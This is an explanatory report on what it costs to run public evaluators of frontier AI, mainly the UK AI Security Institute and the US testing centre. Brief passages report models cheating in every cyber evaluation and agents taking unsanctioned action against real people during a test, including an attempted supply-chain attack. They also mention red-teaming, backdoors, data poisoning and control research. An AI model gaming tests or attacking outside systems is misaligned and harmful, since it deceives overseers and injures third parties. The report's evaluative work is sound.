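# How much does it cost to regulate frontier AI models?

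## What a regulator of frontier AI does and how its cost is counted

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build such models, and one model may write software, answer medical questions and help someone plan a cyberattack. According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, this breadth separates frontier AI from conventional tools, which perform one task. The breadth also makes the cost of oversight harder to estimate. A medicines regulator can test a drug against the illness on its label, but a frontier model has no single stated use to test against. The group of models that count as frontier can also change within months.

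Since 2023, the UK, the US and the EU have each set up a public body that examines frontier AI models. Their budgets are hard to compare because the bodies do different work and the published figures include different things.

### Four jobs with different costs

Most of the public work so far has been model evaluation, which means structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, named four things to test for: help a model could give criminals or weapon-makers, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, weak safeguards, and abilities that might let a model escape human control. In a cyber test, for instance, evaluators may give a model a simulated computer network and a human attacker's tools, then record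 how far it gets.

Building that test takes engineers to make the network and security specialists to judge whether success there would predict success elsewhere. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that has estimated the cost of the US testing centre's work, expects much of this spending to come early. It argues that a suite of tests can run for many years before it needs major changes, so a new body can hire many engineers at the start and move them to other tasks later. That is probably too optimistic an estimate for some kinds of test. A test stops being informative once every new model passes it, and IFP regards tests for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a secret signal sets off) as an open research problem that could require many more staff. Some of the expense may also fall on other agencies, because tests concerning chemical, biological or nuclear weapons draw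 on sensitive government knowledge and IFP expects the US centre to develop them with partners such as the Department of Energy.

Running the tests is a separate expense that recurs with every new model. The body pays for staff and for compute, the processing power that the model uses. A model's score depends partly on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps, so staff have to try several versions to find the one that gets the best performance. Then, as IFP describes, they read through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. The cost grows with the number of models, tests and attempts at each test.

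Supervision is continuing oversight of a developer through information requests, inspections and follow-up. For example, if a company promises to repair a weak safeguard, a supervisor might check three months later whether it did. This work needs lawyers and inspectors as well as engineers, and it continues even in years when no developer releases a model. Its cost depends more on how many developers the law covers and how much it requires of them than on how many models they release.

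Enforcement starts when a supervisor suspects a breach. Staff investigate, the regulator issues an order or a fine, and the developer may go to court. The costs are irregular because a regulator may go several years without a case and then need a legal team for one dispute, which continues after the models it concerns are out of use. The regulator also has to keep some legal capacity in years without a case, since a developer has little reason to fear a regulator that can't afford to sue.

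### Which bodies can compel a developer

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) builds and runs tests. Its founding paper stated that it "is not a regulator", that its evaluations would not designate any system as safe, and that it would bear no responsibility for release decisions. Its legal position is much the same three years later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot force companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. The Commons committee also listed the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of a power to stop among the gaps in British law.

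This may change. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) committed ministers to exploring stronger legal protections. Later that month, the comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described a proposed clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their platforms. If Parliament passes the clause, the inspections will need staff, a cost that UK AISI's past budgets did not have to cover.

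The AI Security Institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the present name on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a Commons committee, Kyle (2025) explained that it better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. As part of the change, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The institute's own website lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while its GOV.UK page lists it under the Cabinet Office, so tracing its spending over several years may mean reading both departments' accounts.

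The American body has had three names. It started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) confirmed that it would stay within the agency. The Commerce Department presented the change as a break with regulation "under the guise of national security". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By 12 October Reuters was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Most of the argument about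 its budget took place while it was called CAISI, so that name is still handier for discussing the figures.

The centre has not had the power to license or fine under any of these names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its official mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers, leading evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helping industry write voluntary standards. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it spends some of its money on diplomacy. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes vehicles into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards.

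The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator in this stronger sense because it enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission evaluate models, demand information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions. The office's total staff is a poor measure of enforcement, because the Commission's *European AI Office* also lists units for robotics, health and the promotion of AI across the economy. Figures from UK AISI and CAISI can help establish the cost of skilled testing, but not the cost of making a reluctant company comply.

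### How to read a budget figure

Public bodies usually count staff in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two people who each work half the week count as one FTE, and someone who joins full-time in the middle of the year counts as half. A headcount would count each of these three people as one. Either count may leave out borrowed staff. IFP notes that other US agencies can lend people to CAISI without repayment, in which case the lending agency pays for their work.

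Salary is only part of what an employee costs. Take an invented engineer on $100,000 a year:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Salary | $100,000 |
| Pension, health insurance and payroll taxes | $35,000 |
| Share of managers, recruiters, lawyers and IT support | $25,000 |
| Share of office, security and equipment | $20,000 |
| **All-in cost** | **$180,000** |

Analysts often estimate the all-in cost of an employee by applying a multiplier to the salary, which avoids pricing expenses such as desks and pensions separately. For CAISI, IFP multiplies a salary of $195,200, the top step of the highest ordinary federal grade in Washington, by 1.8 to get about $350,000 per FTE. The multiplier comes from NIST's budget, where internal operations cost 1.78 times salaries once outside research contracts, grants and contracted services are excluded.

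That shortcut is reasonable but has flaws. IFP applies the same salary to everyone and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior technical staff. NIST also runs six laboratories, and a ratio that includes their upkeep may not suit a team that works mainly on computers. An analyst who adds office rent to an all-in figure counts the rent twice. Compute and outside contractors are not part of the all-in figure in IFP's model, which counts them separately.

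One-off costs should be counted separately from recurring ones. If recruiting, vetting and equipping the invented engineer costs $20,000, she costs $200,000 in her first year and $180,000 in each year after it. A growing body will therefore look more expensive per person than it will once its size settles. Income can also be one-off, so two estimates of the same centre's funding can differ without either being wrong. The Associated Press gave CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year. IFP put its funding at about $15 million, because it added half of a $10 million loan that a federal technology fund had spread over two years. The loan pays for work, but a centre cannot rely on it to promise anyone a permanent job.

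Three further US budget terms are easy to confuse. A budget request is what the President asks for, an authorisation is the amount a law permits, and an appropriation is the money Congress provides. Congress can authorise a sum and then appropriate less, or nothing. In 2026, CAISI had a different figure for each. Congress appropriated $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the President requested nearly three times as much, $27 million, for fiscal 2027. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June the House science committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, which FedScoop put at $20 million a year.

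UK AISI lists its annual funding separately from its priority access to the country's publicly funded supercomputers, so the annual figure probably leaves out much of what the state spends on the institute's compute.

### The public bill and the developers' bill

Regulation also costs the companies that have to obey it. They write safety documents, run their own tests, answer questions and give up engineers' time to inspectors. These compliance costs appear in the developers' accounts. An estimate of what a law will cost developers does not measure the size of its regulator. Adding compliance costs to the regulator's own costs gives the cost of the rules to society as a whole, not the cost of the regulator alone.

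The regulator's costs and the developers' costs affect each other. When a developer gives a public body free use of a model, the body saves the access charges it would otherwise pay. When a law makes developers test their own models and submit the results, the regulator may run fewer tests, but it then needs people who can tell whether the results are sound or make the model look better than it is. The British founding paper reported in 2023 that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies and that governments had no means of verifying them. A law might instead require each developer to hire an outside auditor, which would shift much of the cost of checking from the public budget to developers without reducing it.

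A levy on regulated firms pays for their regulator, so taxpayers may pay little or nothing while the regulator's budget stays as large as before. The budget is therefore the relevant figure for what a public body needs, whoever funds it.

### Kinds of evidence

No government has yet run a mature regulator of frontier AI for long enough for its accounts to show the cost, so estimates have to draw on several kinds of evidence. The most direct evidence is the accounts of existing bodies. Their main weakness is that they record what a government chose to spend, which may differ greatly from what the work required. For example, the Associated Press put CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although the two do similar testing.

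The budgets of bank, nuclear and medicines regulators show what legally enforceable supervision costs. But these regulators differ from an AI regulator in how many firms they oversee and how fast the products change, and any rule for scaling their budgets involves guesswork. Measured input costs, such as salaries, rents and the price of one test run, are more exact, but turning them into a budget requires first deciding how many people to hire and how many tests to run.

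A bottom-up estimate makes those decisions openly, by listing tasks, assigning staff to each and adding the other costs. Its accuracy depends on the list, and the people who write it may have a view about how long it should be. IFP, which argues for more funding, puts a fully equipped CAISI at more than three times the cost of a limited one, mainly because the larger version takes on more tasks with bigger teams. Workload forecasts project how many models and developers a regulator will oversee in later years, and they can suddenly become wrong if a legislature changes the threshold that decides which models the law covers.

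## Government accounts: the UK AI Security Institute and smaller national institutes

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI as one of the largest and best-funded government bodies examining the catastrophic risks of AI. The government has published a budget figure for the institute for every financial year (April to March) from 2025/26 to 2029/30. These figures are plans, and the department that drew them up warned that its final spending might differ.

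### The budget from 2023 to 2030

UK AISI began with £100 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Transformer doesn't state what period that sum covers, so it can't be treated as an annual cost.

The government's 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) divided the money by year in its *Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030*. The institute was to get £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, which is a 9 per cent cut followed by a freeze. DSIT expected its total research budget to grow faster than inflation over those four years and to add up to £58.5 billion,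 of which the institute's share is about 0.4 per cent.

The plan changed after a year. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million, equal to half its four-year allocation, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say what period the money would cover. If the institute receives it in equal parts over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. The annual increase would be smaller if the money were spread over more years.

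The New York Times wrote that £360 million of government money backs the institute. The match with the sum of £240 million and £120 million must be a coincidence, because the newspaper published its figure five months before the Treasury's announcement. The figure probably includes money from the early years. The newspaper also compared this multi-year total with a single year's funding for the American centre, which makes the gap look much wider than the eightfold difference between their annual budgets.

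DSIT wrote the plan, but in July 2026, partway through the financial year, the Prime Minister divided DSIT's functions among other departments and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office (*Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

### What the budget line covers

In its only footnote to the institute's line, DSIT said the money would "maintain current operations". It specified what it had left out of some other lines in the table, but it did not break down UK AISI's £66 million into grants, compute and administration, so readers have to work out from other evidence what the money pays for.

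The budget line probably includes at least some grants, since the institute was already awarding them when DSIT wrote the plan. The AI Security Institute puts its grant funding at more than £15 million, but this is a running total, not an annual cost. It also writes of "mobilising" the money, which may include contributions from partners. Its largest programme, the Alignment Project, does have outside funders. The institute announced in February 2026 that new partners had brought the total to £27 million and that the first round would support 60 projects. The other programmes are much smaller. Twenty researchers or teams won systemic safety grants of up to £200,000 each, so that round cost at most £4 million. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* described a further £5 million programme with the same limit per grant.

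The AI Security Institute's budget probably excludes most of the compute it uses. The institute has priority access to public supercomputing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. Other researchers use those machines too, so it would be wrong to add the whole sum to the institute's budget. But even 1% of it would be £15 million, a quarter of the institute's planned budget for a year.

Developers can also supply computing in kind. The Treasury's October package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's budget will include only the public money. The credits are valued at list price, which may be well above what it costs the companies to run the models, so £200 million is an upper limit on their value.

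Administration is the least certain of the three. UK AISI works in a government building on Parliament Square, and its staff can use government offices in six other places. If the parent department pays for the building, security and payroll from a central budget, the institute's budget line understates its full cost. A new regulator without a large department behind it would have to pay for these itself.

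### Staff and spending per head

The latest full headcount is from August 2025, when UK AISI said it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff. The technical team passed 30 researchers only in May 2024 and now has more than a hundred. Narayan (2026) repeated that figure as AI minister in October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

The New York Times gave a much lower total in May 2026, "roughly 100 employees". This is probably a count of the technical staff alone. The institute's own description lists policy, operations and strategy teams in addition to its hundred-odd technical staff, and the institute would be unlikely to have kept up its output if it had lost more than half its staff in nine months. The difference matters to anyone using the institute as a benchmark, because £66 million is £660,000 a head with 100 staff and £264,000 with 250.

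The next table uses the August 2025 headcount and the 2025/26 budget. Because the timing of the grants is unclear, it shows one case in which the institute pays out £15 million evenly over three years and another in which it pays out the full amount in one year.

| Spending counted | Total | Per employee (250) | Per technical employee (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | £66m | £264,000 | £733,000 |
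| Without £5m of grants | £61m | £244,000 | £678,000 |
| Without £15m of grants | £51m | £204,000 | £567,000 |

The second case is extreme, and the true figure without grants is probably nearer £244,000. All of these figures are based on 250 people working full-time, so they are a little too low if many staff work part-time.

A substantial part of the AI Security Institute's 2025/26 budget must go on grants, compute, contractors and other running costs rather than pay. Outside the senior leadership, salaries stop at £145,000, and the institute adds a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of base salary. If all 250 people earned the maximum and received the full pension contribution, pay and pensions would come to about £47 million, leaving £19 million of the budget. Payroll tax and the leaders' higher salaries would take some of the remainder, but most staff surely earn less than the maximum.

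At the exchange rate the New York Times used, £264,000 is about $350,000, the same as IFP's estimate of the all-in cost of an employee at the American centre. The match is partly a coincidence, because the British figure, unlike IFP's, includes whatever the institute spends on compute and contractors. IFP also assumed a single salary, which is roughly the most that UK AISI pays anyone below its senior leaders. Counting the same expenses, a British evaluator probably costs less than the American estimate.

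In August 2025 UK AISI had about 160 people in non-technical roles, nearly two for each technical employee. A budget that covered only technical staff would have left out most of its employees. Some of the non-technical staff run programmes that a body that only tests models could do without, such as grants and international work.

### What the money has produced

UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director. Testing began in November 2023, so that is about 15 models a year. Dividing the £66 million budget by 15 gives £4.4 million a model, but this is a poor estimate of what a test costs because the budget also pays for research, software, grants and advice to the rest of government.

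The institute can work quickly when a developer cooperates. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it withheld from the public because it could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. UK AISI published its findings on the model six days later. Its red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses in their safeguards, needed about six hours to get hacking advice from a new version of ChatGPT. The institute passes such results to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

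In December 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of results and found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Some of the institute's research goes well beyond testing individual models. It published a study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, on how AI persuades people, and worked with Anthropic on the largest study to date of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

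The institute's software may be among the better uses of its money. Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, has been free to use since April 2024, and governments, companies and universities now work with it. The institute has since released tools for isolating models during tests, reading the records of what they did, and running experiments on controlling them. This software is hard to price because much of its value goes to organisations that pay nothing towards it.

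Other results are not public. The institute runs exercises with national security bodies to prepare them for new AI capabilities, and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Counting its publications therefore underestimates what the budget bought.

UK AISI's budget has paid for very little enforcement. The institute's researchers do not receive information about how developers train their leading models, and it does not pay for inspectors to demand that information or lawyers to defend such a demand in court.

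### A flat budget and a growing workload

Under the 2025 plan, £60 million would have bought less each year. The table below assumes inflation of 2 per cent a year, the Bank of England's target. Its last column adds the new £120 million in equal parts over three years, though the Treasury might spread it differently.

| Financial year | 2025 plan, cash | 2025 plan, in 2025/26 prices | With £120m over three years, in 2025/26 prices |
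|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m | £66.0m | £66.0m |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £58.8m | £58.8m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £57.7m | £96.1m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £56.5m | £94.2m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £55.4m | £92.4m |

Without the new money, the institute's budget for 2029/30 would have been worth 16 per cent less than its 2025/26 budget with inflation at 2 per cent a year, or 19 per cent less with inflation at 3 per cent. If the cost of each employee also rose by 2 per cent a year and the institute spent the same share of its budget on staff, it could have afforded about 210 people instead of 250.

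The number of models matters more than inflation. If that number doubled by 2029/30 while the budget lost 16 per cent of its value, the money available for each model would fall by 58 per cent. The institute could respond by testing fewer models or by testing each one less thoroughly. It already tests models from beyond a few American companies. In 2026 it evaluated models with openly available weights, including the Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that the best open models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

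Each evaluation is also becoming more demanding. The institute found in 2026 that an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, can solve harder problems when evaluators let it use more compute. A test with a low compute limit is cheaper but may miss a dangerous ability. The institute also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so staff cannot assume that a high score reflects real ability.

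Testing can itself cause harm, and preventing this costs money. In 2026, during what UK AISI called a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, strengthened the security of its test environment and investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people's systems rely on). On 1 October it acknowledged that some of the security work was unfinished. A plan to maintain 2025 operations could hardly have budgeted for this work.

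The institute has released two tools that partly offset these pressures. One, optstop, ends a test once its result is precise enough and uses the saved compute where uncertainty is higher. The other, Transect, helps staff find the parts of a long record that deserve a closer look. But ministers are also adding to the workload. Narayan announced in October 2026 that the institute would take a significant role in technical standards, and the Cabinet Office has it working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

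It is therefore hard to tell whether even £100 million a year would be enough. DSIT based the £60 million on what the institute was already doing, not on an estimate of what later models would require. The Treasury's decision to add so much only a year later suggests that ministers had come to think the first figure was too low.

### Smaller national institutes

The New York Times reports that Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed institutes similar to the British one, but it gives budgets only for the British and American bodies. The other institutes' costs would be a useful check on UK AISI's, though a comparison has to allow for two differences in how countries organise the work.

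Where a government puts its evaluators affects how much of their cost appears in its accounts. UK AISI's first French partner, in February 2024, was Inria, an existing national research institute for digital science. When a government gives AI testing to such an institute, the staff may stay on the institute's payroll and the work may have no budget line of its own. The testing then looks almost free, although it takes researchers' time away from other work.

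Institutes also differ in how much they use their partners' work. Australia opened its institute in 2026, and in May it agreed with UK AISI to share research findings and work together on evaluation methods. New institutes can use Inspect without paying to develop it, and UK AISI began publishing parts of its other research software in June. In a joint exercise in 2025, members of an international network of institutes divided up tests of AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

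A small institute can therefore do useful work for much less than £60 million a year, but the British budget covers part of the cost of that work. Doing the same work without the other institutes might cost far more, so the cheapest institute's spending is a poor estimate of what an independent evaluator would cost.

Money also does not guarantee access to models. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Another country with as many engineers could still have been unable to test Mythos.

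## Government accounts: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI does much the same testing as UK AISI on a far smaller budget, and Congress decides its funding one year at a time. The US fiscal year is named after the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026. As of early December 2026, Congress had not decided whether to provide the $27 million the President requested for fiscal 2027.

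### Three figures for one budget

Published figures for the centre's current budget are $10 million, $11 million and $15 million. The lowest comes from the statement that congressional negotiators issued with the 2026 spending bill. Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending bills, quotes the statement as setting aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research, of which "up to $10,000,000" was for work through CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have spent only $6 million on the centre and still followed the statement, as long as it spent at least $55 million on AI research in total.

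Later accounts often leave out the words "up to". In a letter to House appropriators, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations described the $10 million as allocated to the centre (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to increase it but did not suggest an amount.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives the $11 million figure as the centre's "existing base" but doesn't explain the additional million, which is probably an adjustment for inflation. NIST recorded $56 million for its whole AI programme in 2026 and added $947,000 for rising costs before it calculated the request. If it assigned all of that adjustment to CAISI, the centre's base would be $10.947 million, and the requested increase of $16.053 million would bring it to exactly $27 million. The rest of the AI programme would get $46 million in both years.

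Gates and Szakal (2026), of NIST's budget staff, described the plan in *NIST Budget Update* as growth from $11 million to $28 million. They seem to have counted the inflation adjustment twice, by adding the AI programme's $17 million increase over the amount Congress enacted to $11 million, which already includes the adjustment. The increase over the adjusted base would be only $16 million, so the $27 million in the formal request is the safer figure.

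IFP's $15 million figure includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan to the centre from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration (GSA) manages to help federal agencies pay for computer systems. NIST recorded a $4.3 million transfer from GSA for "IT modernization" in 2025. This may be part of the loan, although NIST does not name the project. If so, the centre may not have received exactly $5 million each year, and $15 million is only approximate for 2026. Any repayment would also come out of later budgets.

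All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Congress set aside at most $10 million, the 2027 request starts from $11 million, and $15 million is closest to what the centre could have spent in 2026.

None of these figures records what CAISI actually spent. Congress gave NIST's AI programme $51.0 million in 2025, but the agency committed only $38.2 million of it, about three-quarters. It had 81 AI posts that year and got 67 FTE of work from them. NIST then planned to commit $70.0 million in 2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation, so it seems to have carried the unspent money forward. The NIST figures cover the whole AI programme, and CAISI may have committed a larger or smaller share of its own money. They show that an appropriation can be well above a year's actual spending when an agency has trouble hiring or signs contracts late.

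### The 2027 request in Congress

The President proposed cutting NIST's budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Most of the cut, $663 million, is money for one-off projects that members of Congress added to the 2026 budget, but the agency's laboratory programmes would also lose 14 per cent. The expansion of CAISI is the only increase in the request.

Cuts elsewhere in NIST could reduce the benefit of the increase to the centre. NIST's biotechnology programme would lose 35 per cent of its funding and its cybersecurity programme about $4.5 million. CAISI tests models for biological and cyber threats, so it is most likely to need help from staff in these programmes. NIST planned to keep their posts and cut contracts, grants and equipment, which limits the damage.

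The House Appropriations Committee acted first, voting 32 to 28 on 13 May to approve the bill that funds NIST, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The committee's Democrats put the bill's funding for NIST's research programmes at $725 million, $119 million less than in 2026. That is about $4 million below the President's request. The House could fund CAISI's increase in full within that total, but NIST would have to take slightly more from its other laboratories than under the request. Gates and Szakal's summary of the House bill gives no separate amount for CAISI.

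The Senate took much longer. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reported that the Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft bills on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year had begun. The summary in the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses general support for AI research at NIST and two other science agencies but gives no amount for CAISI.

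Until Congress passes a final bill, NIST depends on a continuing resolution, a temporary law that usually keeps agencies at the previous year's rate of spending. The current resolution expires on 11 December. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, described funding levels as unsettled while negotiations continued.

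The delay reduces the staff time available in 2027, because the request assumes that new staff will work for about three-quarters of the year on average. If all 34 recruits started on 1 April, halfway through the fiscal year, they would supply 17 FTE in 2027 instead of the planned 25.

### What the extra $16 million would buy

NIST divides the increase into about $11 million for rapid testing of American and foreign models and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The $5 million also covers promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values", so not all of the money is for testing dangerous capabilities.

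NIST also breaks the increase down by type of spending. The last column below divides each amount by the 25 FTE the centre would gain in the first year.

| Type of spending | Increase | Share | Per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $3.71m | 23.1% | $148,000 |
| Benefits | $1.37m | 8.5% | $55,000 |
| Research contracts | $2.96m | 18.5% | $119,000 |
| Services from outside government | $2.13m | 13.3% | $85,000 |
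| Goods and services from other federal bodies | $0.58m | 3.6% | $23,000 |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | $1.92m | 11.9% | $77,000 |
| Equipment | $1.83m | 11.4% | $73,000 |
| Grants | $0.83m | 5.2% | $33,000 |
| Maintenance, supplies, travel, transport and printing | $0.72m | 4.5% | $29,000 |
| Rent | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| **Total** | **$16.05m** | **100%** | **$642,000** |

CAISI would spend about $5.1 million, or 32 per cent, on pay and benefits for its new employees, and almost exactly the same amount on research contracts and services from outside government. Spending this much on outside work may be sensible for a small centre, since a contractor can supply a biologist or a simulated computer network for a few months without the government creating a permanent post. But the centre still needs staff who can judge the contractor's work.

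The request doesn't list compute separately, so it doesn't show what share of an evaluator's budget goes on running models. NIST could record cloud time as an outside service or a miscellaneous charge, and it would probably record servers as equipment. Those three lines total $5.9 million, but they must also cover ordinary laptops, telephones and other services, so the new compute probably costs much less than that. Some research contracts may also include compute.

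The request includes no rent because NIST has its own buildings and pays for them from a separate account. Gates and Szakal put that account's annual operating costs at $53.8 million for 2027, or about $21,000 for each of the 2,506 FTE NIST expected to have. This average includes laboratories that cost far more to run than an office, so it would overstate the cost of a desk for an AI evaluator. A new regulator without a campus would still have to pay for space that CAISI's own budget doesn't have to cover.

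CAISI probably also saves money on administration because it can use NIST's central offices for recruitment, purchasing and finance. NIST also has no plan to build a large grants team inside the centre. Of the 34 new posts, 29 are for scientists, engineers and other technical specialists, and only five are for managers, analysts and support staff. UK AISI, by contrast, had nearly two non-technical employees for each technical one in August 2025.

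### Why an employee costs four times the salary

The increase is about $640,000 per FTE, or $470,000 per post. The figures differ because NIST expects to fill the posts gradually. It subtracts 25 per cent of salaries for the months when posts are vacant, which reduces 34 posts to 25 FTE. It shows no similar reduction for equipment and contracts, so each FTE accounts for a larger share of them in the first year.

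Neither figure is a good estimate of the cost once the centre is fully staffed. A full year's pay for 34 people would be $4.95 million, and benefits at the same rate would add about $1.83 million. If every other item stayed the same, the increase would cost $17.7 million a year, or about $520,000 per FTE. If the equipment were a one-off purchase, the cost per FTE would fall to about $470,000 in later years. For those years, $470,000 to $520,000 is a better guide than $640,000.

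Pay accounts for only $148,000 of the first-year figure, or about $203,000 with benefits. The remaining $439,000 covers the other items in the table, much of it for work by people outside the centre, so $640,000 is not the cost of employing an AI evaluator.

A fair comparison with IFP's $350,000 per FTE excludes NIST's research contracts, grants, outside services and purchases from other federal bodies. The rest of NIST's requested increase is about $9.5 million, or $382,000 per FTE, which is fairly close to IFP's estimate. However, IFP assumed a much higher salary, while NIST's figure covers equipment and communications charges, which may include some compute. Multiplying 25 FTE by $350,000 gives $8.75 million, a little over half of what NIST requested, and a planner would still have to add contracts and compute.

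A high cost per employee is normal for NIST's AI work. In 2026, the AI programme had $56 million and 82 FTE, or about $683,000 per FTE. NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole had about $370,000 per FTE, excluding projects that members of Congress added. UK AISI's figure is also much lower, at about $350,000 per employee, but that institute already exists, has many non-technical staff and probably gets most of its compute from outside its budget.

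### The cost of a published report

NIST attached one performance measure to the increase, the number of published reports on tests of frontier models, and set targets for it with and without the money. The table assumes that Congress would provide the extra $16.053 million every year, with no further adjustment for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Reports with the increase | Reports without it | Extra reports | Cost per extra report |
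|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 4 | 4 | $4.0m |
| 2028 | 10 | 4 | 6 | $2.7m |
| 2029 | 12 | 5 | 7 | $2.3m |
| 2030 | 12 | 5 | 7 | $2.3m |
| 2031 | 12 | 5 | 7 | $2.3m |

The extra reports would at first cost $4 million each, compared with $2.75 million for those the centre could already produce (the $11 million base divided by four reports). The later fall to $2.3 million is plausible, because in 2027 the centre would still be hiring staff and building reusable tests. However, NIST does not explain how it chose the targets, and it may have picked twelve reports a year simply because that is one a month.

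This is a crude measure, partly because much of the centre's work does not lead to a published report. A test of an unreleased model may produce only a private warning to the developer, and results on biological weapons may go only to security agencies. The result also depends heavily on how much of the rapid testing budget is counted towards the reports, and NIST does not give enough information to work this out. If the $5 million for research and published evaluations alone paid for all of the extra reports, each would cost $1.25 million in 2027, less than a third of the figure in the table.

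Reports also vary in how much work they take. One might compare several Chinese models on standard tests, while another might examine a single model for months. A centre under pressure to meet the target could publish two short reports instead of one long one and appear twice as productive. UK AISI's figure of £4.4 million per model is crude for similar reasons.

The table is still useful for checking proposals. For example, NIST's targets would be a reason to doubt that a public body could publish thorough evaluations of thirty models a year for $10 million.

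### A debate without an agreed figure

An appropriation lasts for a year, but on 25 June 2026 the House science committee considered a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for longer. Roll Call reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032, or $120 million in total. The annual amount is double the 2026 appropriation but $7 million less than the President requested for 2027.

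Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called its figure of $20 million "insufficient" because the centre would have too many responsibilities for the money. He offered an amendment to raise the authorisation to $100 million a year but withdrew it, acknowledging that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money" the centre needed. He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want the funding question to endanger the bill. The committee unanimously approved the bill with the $20 million figure.

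The bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, conceded that he did not know the right number and withdrew that amendment too.

The $20 million figure is weak evidence of what the work costs, because the two members who did most to shape the bill thought it was too low and accepted it to keep the bill moving. The $100 million figure has little more justification in the public debate, although it is fairly close to IFP's $84 million estimate, which is based on a list of tasks. Within a few months, officials and legislators discussed annual budgets of $10 million, $20 million, $27 million and $100 million for a centre with broadly the same mandate.

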